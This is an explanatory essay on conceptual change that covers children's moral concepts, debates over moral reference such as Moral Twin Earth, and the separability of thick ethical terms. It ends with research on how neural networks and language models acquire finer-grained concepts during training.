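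Children's understanding of fairness could undergo conceptual change if "fair" first means "equal" to them and later means something like "what each person is due". This would resemble the change in the concept of a baby, in which being born to a parent replaces helplessness as the central feature. But Nicolas Baumard and colleagues reported in 2012 that children aged 3 and 4 could already give more to those who had contributed more, although a preference for equal shares often hid this ability. If so, young children have both ideas and later learn to balance them differently.

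The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the change in much the same way. Between the preschool years and later childhood, children become better at weighing competing considerations and more willing to accept some unequal sharing. They also learn new facts, and young people who know more about the social causes of inequality tend to support redistributing wealth more. Someone can come to support redistribution by applying the idea of fairness they already had to new information about why some people are poor.

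People can also change how much they care about fairness without changing what they mean by it. In the spaceship game, Arini and colleagues found that older children punished unfair sharing less severely than younger children, but both punished disloyalty to a teammate about equally. In a similar earlier study, British children became more lenient about both offenses with age. The researchers suggest that children learn what matters most to the people around them, though the samples may not represent their countries.

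On this evidence, most of the change in ideas of fairness is enrichment. An adult can agree with a 5-year-old that equal shares are fair when nobody has worked harder or needs more, so the child's thought still has an equivalent in the adult's concepts. Children who could not make sense of an unequal share being fair would be better evidence for conceptual change than children who understood the idea and rejected it.

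### Moral learning as theory revision

Marjorie Rhodes and Henry Wellman proposed a more general account in *Moral Learning as Intuitive Theory Revision* (2017). They think children understand the world through intuitive theories, which explain what people do by causes nobody can see directly. Children use an intuitive psychology to explain actions by beliefs and desires, and an intuitive sociology in which belonging to a group creates obligations to its other members. Both theories help them decide whether an act was wrong. Moral learning happens when children revise either theory or get better at combining the two.

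Maja's case shows how this could work. A child may believe throughout that it is wrong to kill someone's flowers on purpose. Once the child understands how a false belief can lead a person to do something she did not intend, the child applies the same principle but judges Maja differently. The concept that changed is psychological, so this counts here as conceptual change outside the moral domain, even though it changes the child's moral judgments.

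Intuitive sociology can have a similar effect. In a 2013 study, Rhodes and Lisa Chalik told children aged 3 to 9 about two invented groups. The children thought harming a member of one's own group was wrong whatever the rules, but were more inclined to think harming someone from the other group was wrong only if a rule forbade it. So the finding that young children consider hitting wrong regardless of rules may depend on who hits whom. A child who later stops believing that people have obligations only to their own group will condemn more acts with the same idea of harm. But if having an obligation to someone is part of what "wrong" means to the child, we could also say that the meaning of "wrong" has changed. Rhodes and Wellman do not need to settle this, because they treat moral judgment as part of these wider theories, not a separate system.

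Their account fits the evidence on false beliefs well, and it allows ideas of fairness to change as children learn why people have different amounts. It also explains why some children might judge an accident harshly even though they think intentions matter, since they may be wrong about what the person intended. It fits less well with the gap between children's judgments of naughtiness and of punishment. A better understanding of minds should affect both judgments unless children also think differently about the person who punishes. That may be why some participants changed their answers about punishment when told that the parents knew the intention, but the younger children in the spaceship game had no one else's ignorance to consider.

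## Do moral words keep their reference when moral beliefs change?

When children start to excuse accidents, they may be learning more about wrongness, or they may be starting to use "wrong" for something else. The same question arises for whole societies. Many people once thought slavery and the divine right of kings were just. If "just" has always referred to the same property, they were mistaken about it. If its reference has changed, they may have been right about the property it referred to then.

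### "Good" as a word like "water"

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) argued that moral words can keep their reference while beliefs change, as "water" does on the causal theory. As a moral realist, Boyd thinks moral statements are true or false largely independently of anyone's moral opinions. Realists have to explain how people with very different ideas of the good can all be talking about the same thing.

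Boyd explains this with a theory of reference. Roughly, a term *t* refers to a property *k* if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using *t* approximately true of *k*. For "water", these mechanisms include ways of recognising samples, teaching, and deference to chemists. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. People have to discover the definition of such a term, and they can revise it as they learn more. So two communities could define "good" differently and still refer to the same property.

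*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (Hambly, 2024) describes the cluster of things that Boyd thought might regulate the use of "good". These things satisfy human needs, and include love, friendship, health and control over one's own life. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster because its members tend to occur together, either because some promote others or because something else sustains them all. Friendship may help people stay healthy, for example, and health makes it easier to see friends. Such a cluster has no exact boundary, and Boyd thinks drawing one would misrepresent it.

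The theory also answers an objection to defining "good". G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good" can't mean, for instance, "what we desire to desire", because someone who understands both expressions can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good (Sayre-McCord, 1997, *'Good' On Twin Earth*). But people who understood the word "water" could also sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Moore's test may show that two expressions differ in meaning, but it doesn't show that they refer to different properties.

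If Boyd is right, someone who resolves to do good at 20 and has wiser moral views at 50 has been aiming at the same thing all along. Boyd argues that scientific methods are reliable only because the theories behind them are already roughly true, and moral reasoning likewise can make progress only if it starts from beliefs that are not too far wrong.

### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that Boyd's theory leads to the relativism he wanted to avoid. Their best-known argument, which they first published in 1991, adapts Putnam's story about a planet where the liquid called "water" is not H₂O. It has six steps:

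1. Suppose that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates its use.
2. Suppose that on Earth this property is producing the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth, people also have a word "good", but what regulates it is whether an act follows a principle that everyone could adopt.
3. The two words otherwise do the same job. People in both places use "good" when reasoning about well-being, usually try to do what they call good, and treat it as especially important in deciding how to act.
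4. It follows from the first two steps that the words refer to different properties. If an Earthling says that killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and a Twin Earthling says it would not, both can be right.
5. But they seem to disagree about the killing, and not just to be talking past each other.
6. So "good" does not refer to whatever property regulates its use.

In the 1996 version, humans meet Martians whose moral reasoning would lead them to a different moral theory even if they reasoned perfectly. Horgan and Timmons think that once the two groups learned each other's languages and began living together, they would translate each other's moral words and debate moral questions. On Boyd's theory they could not do this, because their moral claims would be incommensurable.

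The same problem could arise between two people on Earth. Putnam described a colleague who thought it was wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even on public schools. Horgan and Timmons identify him as the philosopher Robert Nozick. Putnam thought the colleague's view gave far too much weight to property rights. Both had thought hard about the question, and more reflection seemed unlikely to lead them to agree. If different standards regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory implies that they did not really disagree.

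### What the role of a moral word can fix

Many philosophers conclude from Moral Twin Earth that a moral word gets its meaning at least partly from its role in guiding choices and feelings such as guilt. Some add that any concept with this role must refer to the same property, which Hambly calls referential stability. Horgan and Timmons themselves use the argument to support noncognitivism, the view that moral words express attitudes or direct action and do not refer to properties. On both views, we shouldn't translate the Twin Earthlings' word for pleasure as "good" if it doesn't guide their choices, even if pleasure regulates our own word.

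But a shared role does little to determine which acts are good. Horgan and Timmons point out that truisms such as "if an act is wrong, all things considered, one ought not to do it" are not enough to pick out a particular property. Someone could therefore keep using "good" for what they should do, and so keep its meaning, while gradually applying it to quite different acts and behaving differently.

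A word's role can also split, as may happen when children stop using "naughty" to decide whom to punish. In Moral Twin Earth, the role is more stable than the cause partly because Horgan and Timmons stipulate the same role on both planets.

### Does the argument misdescribe Boyd's theory?

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For the word "good" to refer to goodness, the causal link between them must also allow people's beliefs about goodness to become more accurate as they keep reasoning.

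Suppose both planets keep reasoning about what is good. If their views converge, they were very probably referring to the same property from the start, and Boyd's theory also implies that they disagreed about it. If their views never converge, even without bias or self-interest, the planets must differ in some other way. Perhaps "good" plays different roles on each planet, or one planet began with much worse beliefs or uses less reliable methods. In each case, Väyrynen argues, it is no longer clear that they mean the same thing. One planet may be reasoning well about some other property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

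The first half of this reply convincingly explains how people who defended slavery could have been talking about justice, since bias can account for much of their error. The second half is weaker. Putnam and Nozick might never have converged, yet they still seem to have disagreed about whether the state should pay for schools. Each planet could also meet Boyd's condition separately, by learning more and more about its own property. Väyrynen assumes that at most one planet is learning about goodness, but the theory of reference was supposed to explain what makes that property the one we call "good".

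Väyrynen also mentions, citing later work by Boyd, that "good" might partially denote two properties, as "mass" does on Field's account. Many disputed moral claims would then be neither true nor false.

### Can we trust intuitions about other speakers?

J. L. Dowell questions step 5, arguing that knowing English lets us communicate and coordinate with other English speakers but doesn't tell us what would make a word in an imaginary language mean the same as one of ours. Putnam's story about water avoids this problem because it asks us to apply our own word. Hambly reports Mark van Roojen's reply that translators judge whether foreign words match their own without already being competent in the other language. Hambly expects Dowell to answer that such judgments are a job for field linguists. Dowell's objection weakens the intuition as evidence but doesn't show that it is wrong.

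In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) accept that the speakers disagree but deny that they must therefore mean the same thing by their moral words. In one of their examples, Kano says it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and Sonya is horrified. She then learns that in Kano's language "conscious" means "able to speak". They had misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Kano approves of torturing people. Similarly, two people who mean different things by "obligatory" may argue about whether giving to charity is obligatory because they disagree about how strong the reasons for giving are.

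Elliott and Isserow defend a different theory, in which moral words get their meaning from their place in ordinary moral thinking, but Boyd could use much of their argument. If it works, step 5 can be true even though "good" refers to different properties on the two planets. But their explanation assumes that both speakers share the concept of what one ought to do, all things considered. If the causal theory also applied to "ought", the same problem would arise.

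### One person on two planets

Two arguments are about a single person's thoughts rather than disagreement between people, so they are closer to the case of a learner whose concepts change.

Hambly begins with an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. Peter moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without noticing. On the causal theory, he eventually expresses two concepts with "water", one for the liquid he remembers and another for the liquid around him, although some philosophers dispute this. He thinks, "There is water in this lake, and there was water in that lake back home, so there is water in both." His reasoning is invalid because "water" changes its reference halfway through, and he could not discover the mistake by reflection.

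In Hambly's own example, Simon moves to a planet where "ought" has the same role in deliberation, advice and criticism but a different property regulates it, and he joins in the local practices. He thinks that James has just done what he ought to do, that John once did what he ought to do back home, and that each has therefore done what he ought at least once. This reasoning is also invalid on the causal theory, but Hambly finds it highly plausible that it is valid. Simon would probably notice that the locals apply "ought" differently. But people on Earth also meet others who apply it differently, and they don't usually conclude that those people have another concept.

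The evidence is that Simon's argument still seems valid to us when we know the whole story. That it seems valid to Simon proves nothing, since Peter's argument seems valid to Peter too.

Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, asks readers for a moral judgment instead of a judgment about meaning. In the thought experiment, you are an astronaut who wakes in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and you say no. She explains that you come from one of two planets. On one, total happiness regulates moral concepts, and after millennia of careful debate people agree that one should push the man. On the other, treating people as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts, and people agree that one should not. Investigators then discover that you are from the first planet,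 so your answer probably results from brain damage.

Sinhababu thinks this doesn't show that it is right to push him. Similar evidence would settle a question about water. If you learned that XYZ regulated "water" in your community and that an injury had scrambled your knowledge of chemistry, you would accept that water is XYZ. Dowell's objection doesn't apply here, because you are using your own word "right" to judge an act. Readers who already favour maximising happiness may not share the intuition, so Sinhababu suggests replacing the first planet with one where "right" applies to killing strangers.

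For a second case, suppose that sexism, racism and deference to the rich have been the strongest influences on how people use the word "right" across all of history, and that concern for everyone's happiness was a brief exception. The causal theory then implies that sexism and racism are right. Boyd could reply that prejudice distorts moral beliefs and doesn't give people knowledge of rightness. But he would need a way to tell distortion from learning without assuming which moral views are correct.

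These cases count more heavily against the causal theory than the original argument, because they don't depend on how we interpret other speakers. They still rest on philosophers' intuitions, and they concern very general words such as "right" and "ought". The result might differ for words such as "cruel", which also describe an act.

### Are some properties easier to refer to?

Reference magnetism is the view that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. David Lewis developed the idea, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson have used it to answer Moral Twin Earth. In a simple version, a word refers to the property with the highest combined score for naturalness and fit with how people use the word.

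Suppose property A scores 9 for fit on Earth and 4 on Twin Earth, B scores 4 and 9, and C scores 7 on both. If use alone determines reference, "good" refers to A on Earth and to B on Twin Earth. But if naturalness also counts, and C scores 5 for it while A and B score 1 each, C has the highest total on both planets, 12 to 10. The speakers then refer to the same property without knowing it, and Simon's reasoning is valid.

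The difficulty is saying what makes a property natural. Lewis thought a property is more natural the more briefly it can be defined in terms of fundamental physics. Hambly objects that the definitions of maximising happiness and of its rivals might all be infinitely long. It is also hard to believe that what we ought to do depends on the length of a definition in physics.

Dunaway and McPherson suggest instead that the natural properties are those that respectable disciplines recognise, which may include ethics if moral properties explain things. Hambly replies with an argument from Michael Rubin. Injustice may help to explain why some societies are unstable. But grossly unequal societies are unjust by both Kantian and utilitarian standards, so this explanation would work equally well on two planets where "justice" referred to different properties. The explanation therefore doesn't show that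 either property is more natural.

A property might instead count as natural because it belongs to the best theory of what people ought to do. Hambly points out that this is no longer much like a causal theory. Sayre-McCord accepts a view of this kind, in which causes still connect our words to particular acts and institutions, but moral theory, not science, determines which of these belong to the same kind. Two communities can therefore mean the same thing by "good" even if their uses of it respond to different natural properties. This also explains why the astronaut need not defer to the investigators.

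The drawback is that we can't find out whether a moral word has kept its reference without doing some moral theory. A historian who knew everything that led people to call slavery just would still need a moral argument to show that they were wrong about justice.

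## Can the evaluation in a thick concept be separated from the description?

If we hear that Tom did something wrong, he may have lied or stolen, but if we hear that he did something cruel, we also know that he harmed someone and either wanted to or didn't care. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "courageous" and "chaste" thick terms because they both describe and evaluate, and words like "good" and "wrong" thin terms because they do little more than evaluate. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), with examples such as treachery, brutality and courage. He thought that the facts determine whether such a word applies, but that applying it usually gives someone a reason to act.

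Many thick concepts belong to a particular way of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, "chaste" has a role only within a certain kind of sexual morality. Suppose someone in 1850 left money for a yearly gift to a chaste young woman of the parish, and today's trustees see nothing good about chastity. If "chaste" just describes a kind of behaviour that the founder also approved of, the trustees can still follow the instructions. If no description picks out the women the founder would have called chaste, it is less clear what the trustees should do.

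### A description plus an attitude

Separabilists think a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part that we can separate, at least in principle. For R. M. Hare, calling an act cruel means roughly saying that it has certain features and that one ought not to do acts with those features. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes a similar analysis to Hare and Charles Stevenson, in which the speaker lists purely descriptive qualities and approves or disapproves of the thing because of them. People who reject the attitude could then keep the description.

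Simon Blackburn argues that we need to separate evaluation from description to criticise other people's concepts. He thinks men who call adult women "cute" are admiring an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, in his view, we have to identify that appearance and deny that it deserves admiration. But someone who thinks the two are inseparable can make nearly the same criticism, by accepting that "cute" has something to do with looking infantile and denying that anything of this sort is admirable in an adult. Blackburn also points out that a thick word can change from praise to criticism. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but not for someone whose main job is to provide hospitality.

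Philippa Foot thought description and evaluation were more closely connected. She argued that anyone who agrees that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also agree that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. By the same reasoning, an overt sexual display would have to be lewd, and therefore bad in some way. Yet many people see nothing bad in what they agree is an overt sexual display, and they are not contradicting themselves. So either an overt sexual display need not be lewd, or calling something lewd does not always condemn it.

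### The outsider

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell published what became the best-known argument against separating the two parts. Philosophers call it the disentangling argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a thick concept is a description plus an attitude, and that the description alone determines what the concept applies to.
2. An outsider could then learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases, without trying to understand why the people who use it admire or condemn those things.
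3. For a word such as "courageous", this is not possible.
4. So "courageous" does not express a description plus an attitude of this kind.

McDowell thought that the outsider has to understand the attitude but doesn't have to share it. The trustees need to understand what the founder admired about chastity, even if they don't admire it themselves. If they had only a list of past winners and how each had behaved, they might not know whether a widow who remarried within a month should qualify.

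Many philosophers explain the outsider's difficulty by shapelessness, the claim that the things a word like "cruel" applies to have nothing in common that we could state without evaluating them. If so, an outsider who had memorised every verdict so far could still get the next one wrong. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a person off the guest list for a party, but it is not cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap. In Simon Kirchin's example, new facts keep changing the verdict. It may be cruel to refuse chocolate to a child who badly wants it, but kind if the chocolate might rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share it after all.

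In its weaker form, shapelessness is only the claim that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a description common to all cruel acts. We could still discover one, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. The stronger claim is that no such description exists. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible is committed to shapelessness. But Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature. McDowell argued only that nothing rules it out, and Kirchin only that it may be true for all we know.

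Väyrynen also argues that the outsider's difficulty may have nothing to do with evaluation. We can't say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" is not an evaluative term on his view. "Horse" and "red" are also hard to define in other words. An outsider may therefore misapply "cruel" because he lacks the concept, whether or not it contains an evaluation. This seems right, so we can't infer inseparability from shapelessness alone. This point doesn't help the trustees, though, because they still need a way to learn the founder's concept.

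### Letting the evaluation complete the description

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that nobody can apply "courageous" correctly without making some evaluations. They argue that this doesn't refute separabilism, because a separabilist doesn't have to say the description alone determines what the word applies to.

In their first type of analysis, the description limits the possible cases and an evaluation selects among them. "Distributively just", for example, means roughly that something is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without specifying which ones. One person may think that equal shares are just, and another that people should receive what they deserve. They use the same concept but disagree about what falls under it. But someone who called helping a stranger "distributively just" would be misusing the term, because helping a stranger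 is not a distribution.

"Selfish" works similarly when we apply it to acts. It means that an act is wrong because of how it favours the agent's own happiness. A strict impartialist will call it selfish to take 10 units of happiness for oneself when one could give 11 to others. Someone who thinks people are allowed to favour themselves to some extent will disagree, but may still call it selfish to take 10 instead of giving 1,000.

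Jonathan Dancy's objection to analyses like these is that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka can accept this, because the descriptive part of "distributively just" picks out a set that includes every distribution, just or unjust.

Elstein and Hurka's second type of analysis is for virtues and vices, and puts a further evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for something more valuable. They consider the Spartans at Thermopylae courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. Someone who risks death to keep a nickel from a robber is only foolhardy. We have to know what is worth dying for to tell these cases apart.

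Putnam had argued that no analysis of this type could work for cruelty. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel. A person who corrupts a young man to stop him from developing a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty is causing something bad, either because one wants it or with indifference to it. The surgeons neither wanted their patients' suffering nor were indifferent to it. If wasting a great talent is bad, the person who corrupts the young man is cruel.

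A defender of inseparability could reply that we must judge which acts are courageous before we can judge whether a goal is good in the way that matters for courage. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible, because it would mean that we could know a goal was good in the ways that matter for courage and benevolence and still have no idea whether it was good in the way that matters for integrity. Greek civilisation was also worth preserving before anyone had to fight for it.

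Their analyses are, as they say, only sketches, but the sketches show that the disentangling argument does not prove inseparability. On their account, people who change their view of what is bad can change their minds about which acts are cruel while keeping the same concept. The trustees can also do their job by finding out which kinds of sexual restraint the founder thought good, without having to agree.

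### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

Hare, McDowell, and Elstein and Hurka all treat the evaluation as part of what a thick word means. Väyrynen, in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, argues that the evaluation is something speakers convey by using the word, not part of its meaning. Speakers often convey more than their words mean. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" usually suggests that some are left, but the sentence is still true if none are. Philosophers call this suggestion a conversational implicature.

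The clearest evidence for Väyrynen's view comes from people who object to a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" Neither of the last two sentences states that she is chaste, yet a speaker who used either would still seem to assume that chastity is good. Background assumptions normally remain when a sentence is negated or turned into a question, but a word's literal meaning doesn't. People can also set the evaluation aside, as in "Whether or not Isolde is chaste, she is in no way better for her sexual restraint."

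Väyrynen explains this by what speakers know about one another. Most people who use "chaste" approve of chastity, and everyone knows this, so listeners assume the speaker approves unless they have a reason not to. The philosopher Brent Kyle thinks the evaluation could still be part of the meaning. On his view, people who reject the evaluation think nothing is chaste, so they avoid asking whether Isolde is, because asking would imply that she might be.

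*Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) tested whether speakers can cancel the evaluation a thick term conveys without contradicting themselves. If the evaluation is an ordinary conversational implicature, they should be able to, just as someone can say she ate some of the cookies and then add that she may have eaten them all. If it is part of the term's meaning, cancelling it should sound like calling something a couch and adding that you aren't saying it is furniture.

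The researchers analysed answers from 779 native English speakers, who took part online after a short training in what "contradict" means. Each participant saw only one type of sentence. One sentence was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
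| --- | --- |
| Part of a word's definition ("couch") | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour ("rude") | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character ("rude") | 7.21 |
| Praise of character ("friendly") | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour ("friendly") | 5.98 |
| Implicature that is usual for the word ("some") | 3.04 |
| Implicature that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

These results are strong evidence that the evaluation is not an ordinary conversational implicature. For negative words, the ratings did not differ reliably from those for definitions. The evaluation was easier to cancel for positive words. In sentences about behaviour, "cruel" averaged 8.05, "courageous" 5.38 and "honest" 5.12.

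Willemsen and Reuter consider two explanations for the difference. The first is that people can easily think of someone who is too honest, but not of someone who is cruel in a good way. Participants did take slightly longer over the positive words, which suggests they may have been thinking of such cases. But the difference also appeared when the sentences were about character, and an honest character is nearly always a good thing. The second explanation is that criticism can damage a person's reputation, so participants may have been unwilling to let speakers take it back. If so, the high ratings for negative words partly reflect disapproval of the speaker.

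Willemsen and Reuter think their results favour the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning, though they accept that it could also be a presupposition. Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, replies that people may be able to set an evaluation aside indirectly even when they can't deny it directly. As of the entry's 2025 revision, experiments had tested only direct denials. Willemsen and Reuter also left out words about religion and sexual morality, such as "chaste", because many people reject the evaluations those words carry. Such words provide Väyrynen's best evidence.

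In a later paper, *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen studied large collections of text and found that "truly" and "really" often emphasise the evaluative side of a word, as in "truly courageous". This helps distinguish words like "courageous" from purely descriptive ones like "narrow", but it doesn't show whether speakers can cancel the evaluation.

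### Words whose evaluation or use has changed

Williams thought that people often lose thick concepts once they begin to question them. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use thick concepts but never ask whether they should. He thought that if they began to ask, they would probably lose some of these concepts, along with the knowledge they had expressed in them. Something like this happens when people who reject the morality behind "lewd" stop using the word. But people can also keep a word and change its evaluation or what they apply it to.

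"Gothic" was long an insult but is now a neutral name for a style of medieval architecture. Renaissance writers such as Giorgio Vasari considered the style barbarous and blamed the Goths for it, but by the nineteenth century architects were deliberately building in it. The word still applies to Chartres Cathedral, so people kept the description and dropped the attitude, as Hare's account would lead us to expect. This is weak evidence against McDowell, however, because anyone can learn to recognise pointed arches and flying buttresses without having a view about whether they are beautiful.

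"Usury" changed differently. The medieval Church condemned charging any interest on a loan as usury. When Europeans came to accept moderate interest, they kept "usury" as a term of condemnation and applied it only to excessive interest, instead of making the word neutral. This fits Elstein and Hurka's account better, because people's evaluations determined what the word applied to. A vow never to practise usury would have ruled out ordinary bank loans for a medieval merchant, but it would not today.

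"Bullying" has come to apply to more kinds of behavior while keeping its evaluation. In the 1970s, researchers mostly used it for repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that researchers had since extended it to adults at work and to messages online, and had often relaxed the requirements of repetition, intention and unequal power. He described similar changes in other concepts related to harm, including abuse and trauma, and called this "concept creep".

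Elstein and Hurka could say that "bullying" has always meant something like mistreatment that is wrong because of how one person uses power over another, and that people have discovered more cases of it. Hare could say that the description changed and people attached the old attitude to the new one. To decide between them, we would need to know whether researchers in the 1970s would have accepted the new cases as bullying once someone explained the harm, or would have insisted that a single incident was something else. McDowell can also explain the change, because he thinks people extend such a word by understanding its point. A school that has long expelled bullies now has to decide whether the penalty was meant for the milder cases too.

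For much of the twentieth century, "queer" was an insult for gay people, but around 1990 activist groups such as Queer Nation in New York began to use it with pride. It also came to include other people who don't fit conventional categories of sexuality or gender. The change from insult to pride suggests that the attitude was separable from the description, but insults may work differently from words like "cruel". Elstein and Hurka treat "Kraut", for example, as a complete description with condemnation added.

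Väyrynen's account fits "queer" especially well. If the evaluation depends on what listeners know about the people who use a word, the same word can be friendly from one speaker and insulting from another, as "queer" still is. Someone who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning would probably have to say that "queer" now has two meanings. Reclaiming "cruel" is harder to imagine, and it had the highest contradiction rating of the thick words that Willemsen and Reuter tested.

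## How do neural networks acquire finer concepts?

People can explain how they use words such as "heavy" or "cruel", but researchers have to infer a neural network's concepts from the numbers it computes. A neural network passes its input, such as a picture or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which goes to the next layer. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that connect the layers, to reduce its errors.

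Most researchers who look inside networks assume that a feature, which stands for some property of the input, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write a layer's activations as a sum:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ is the direction for one feature, such as yellow, and f₁(x) is how strongly the input x has that property. Later layers read the feature by measuring how strongly the activations point in its direction. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, but each measurement then includes some noise from the other features. The assumption that each feature has a single direction is only approximate, since some features, such as the days of the week, seem to need more than one dimension.

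### Why broad distinctions come first

In the early 2000s, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a small network to predict the properties of plants and animals. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from each other. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explained this order using a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. The network is simple enough to solve exactly.

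Suppose the network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can both move, but only the canary can fly and only the salmon can swim. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks this table of items and properties into separate distinctions, including animal versus plant and bird versus fish. Each distinction has a strength, s, which is larger the more of the table it accounts for. If the weights start out small, the network's grasp of a distinction grows as

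a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is its starting value, t is time and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The value of a rises from a₀ to s, and reaches half of s at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.01, this happens at about 0.75τ for a distinction of strength 4 and at about 2.3τ for one of strength 1. The table compares this network with a shallow one, which has a single set of weights and starts from zero.

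| Time | Strength 4, deep network | Strength 1, deep network | Either strength, shallow network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5τ | 12% | 3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 88% | 7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% | 95% |

Only the deep network learns in stages, and smaller starting weights make the stages more sudden. If a₀ is one millionth, a distinction of strength 1 takes about 6.9τ to reach the halfway point, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2.2τ. Saxe and colleagues also proved that when a branching tree generates the data, as in the evolution of species, the broader distinctions are stronger, so the network learns them first.

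The theory also explains some temporary mistakes. While the network can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, it predicts the same properties for the salmon as for the canary. The probability it assigns to a salmon being able to fly rises at first and falls later, although no example showed a flying salmon. Children also make mistakes that nobody taught them, such as saying that worms have bones.

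Some categories have too few members and typical properties for a network to learn them at all. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and each property typical of a category belongs to 60% of its members and 20% of other items. The network can learn a category with 40 members and 40 typical properties, but not one with 35 of each.

### Does the order hold in language models?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the theory to this task. They analysed a table of which words can follow which contexts, and argued that models learn the strongest distinctions in it first. But they treated the representation of each context as numbers that training can adjust freely, whereas in a real model it depends on weights that all contexts share.

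Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested whether GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, learns differences between classes of verbs before differences between individual verbs. Using 450 saved copies from one training run, they compared the nouns the model predicted after "to the" for verbs of giving, such as "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "walk". The two classes began to differ 50 training steps before verbs within a class did. For another pair of classes, "speak" and "meet" against "spray" and "load", both differences appeared at the same time. Differences between the first two classes peaked at step 3,000, while verbs within each class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000. When Jian and Manning counted the words near each verb, differences between individual verbs came first, so the model's order was not just a result of how often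 it had seen each verb.

This is good evidence for the theory, though it comes from one small model and a few kinds of grammar. The effect of a pattern's strength in the data may also depend on model size. *LECAT* (2026) found that how often a category appears with its properties in the training text predicts learning only in larger models, and notes that this is only a correlation. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features for recognisable categories appear only past certain thresholds of training time and model size.

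A network can also be partway between having one concept and having two. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks that see red and blue squares and circles. They compared the direction that separates squares from circles among red things with the direction that does so among blue things. If the two directions are the same, their alignment is 1, and the network has a single feature for shape. At right angles, the alignment is 0. In a linear network, when shape matters more than its interaction with colour, the alignment ends up at

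α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

where νₓ and νᵧ measure how strongly shape interacts with colour in the inputs and in the correct answers. If both are 0.25, the alignment is 0.6. If the answers treat shape and colour separately, νᵧ is 0 and the alignment is 1. In a deeper, non-linear image network, the alignment both rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. As alignment falls, a detector trained to recognise squares among red things makes more mistakes among blue ones.

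### Following features through training

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A crosscoder does this for several networks at once, or for several snapshots of the same network, so one entry can represent the same feature at different times. The entry has a separate vector for each snapshot, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot.

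In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of language models trained for 143,000 steps. For about the first 1,000 steps, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Most features then began to form. Around the same step, feature directions turned sharply, ending up almost at right angles to where they had been, and then kept turning slowly. Some features appeared suddenly and others gradually, so the abrupt stages of the linear theory account for only part of how features form.

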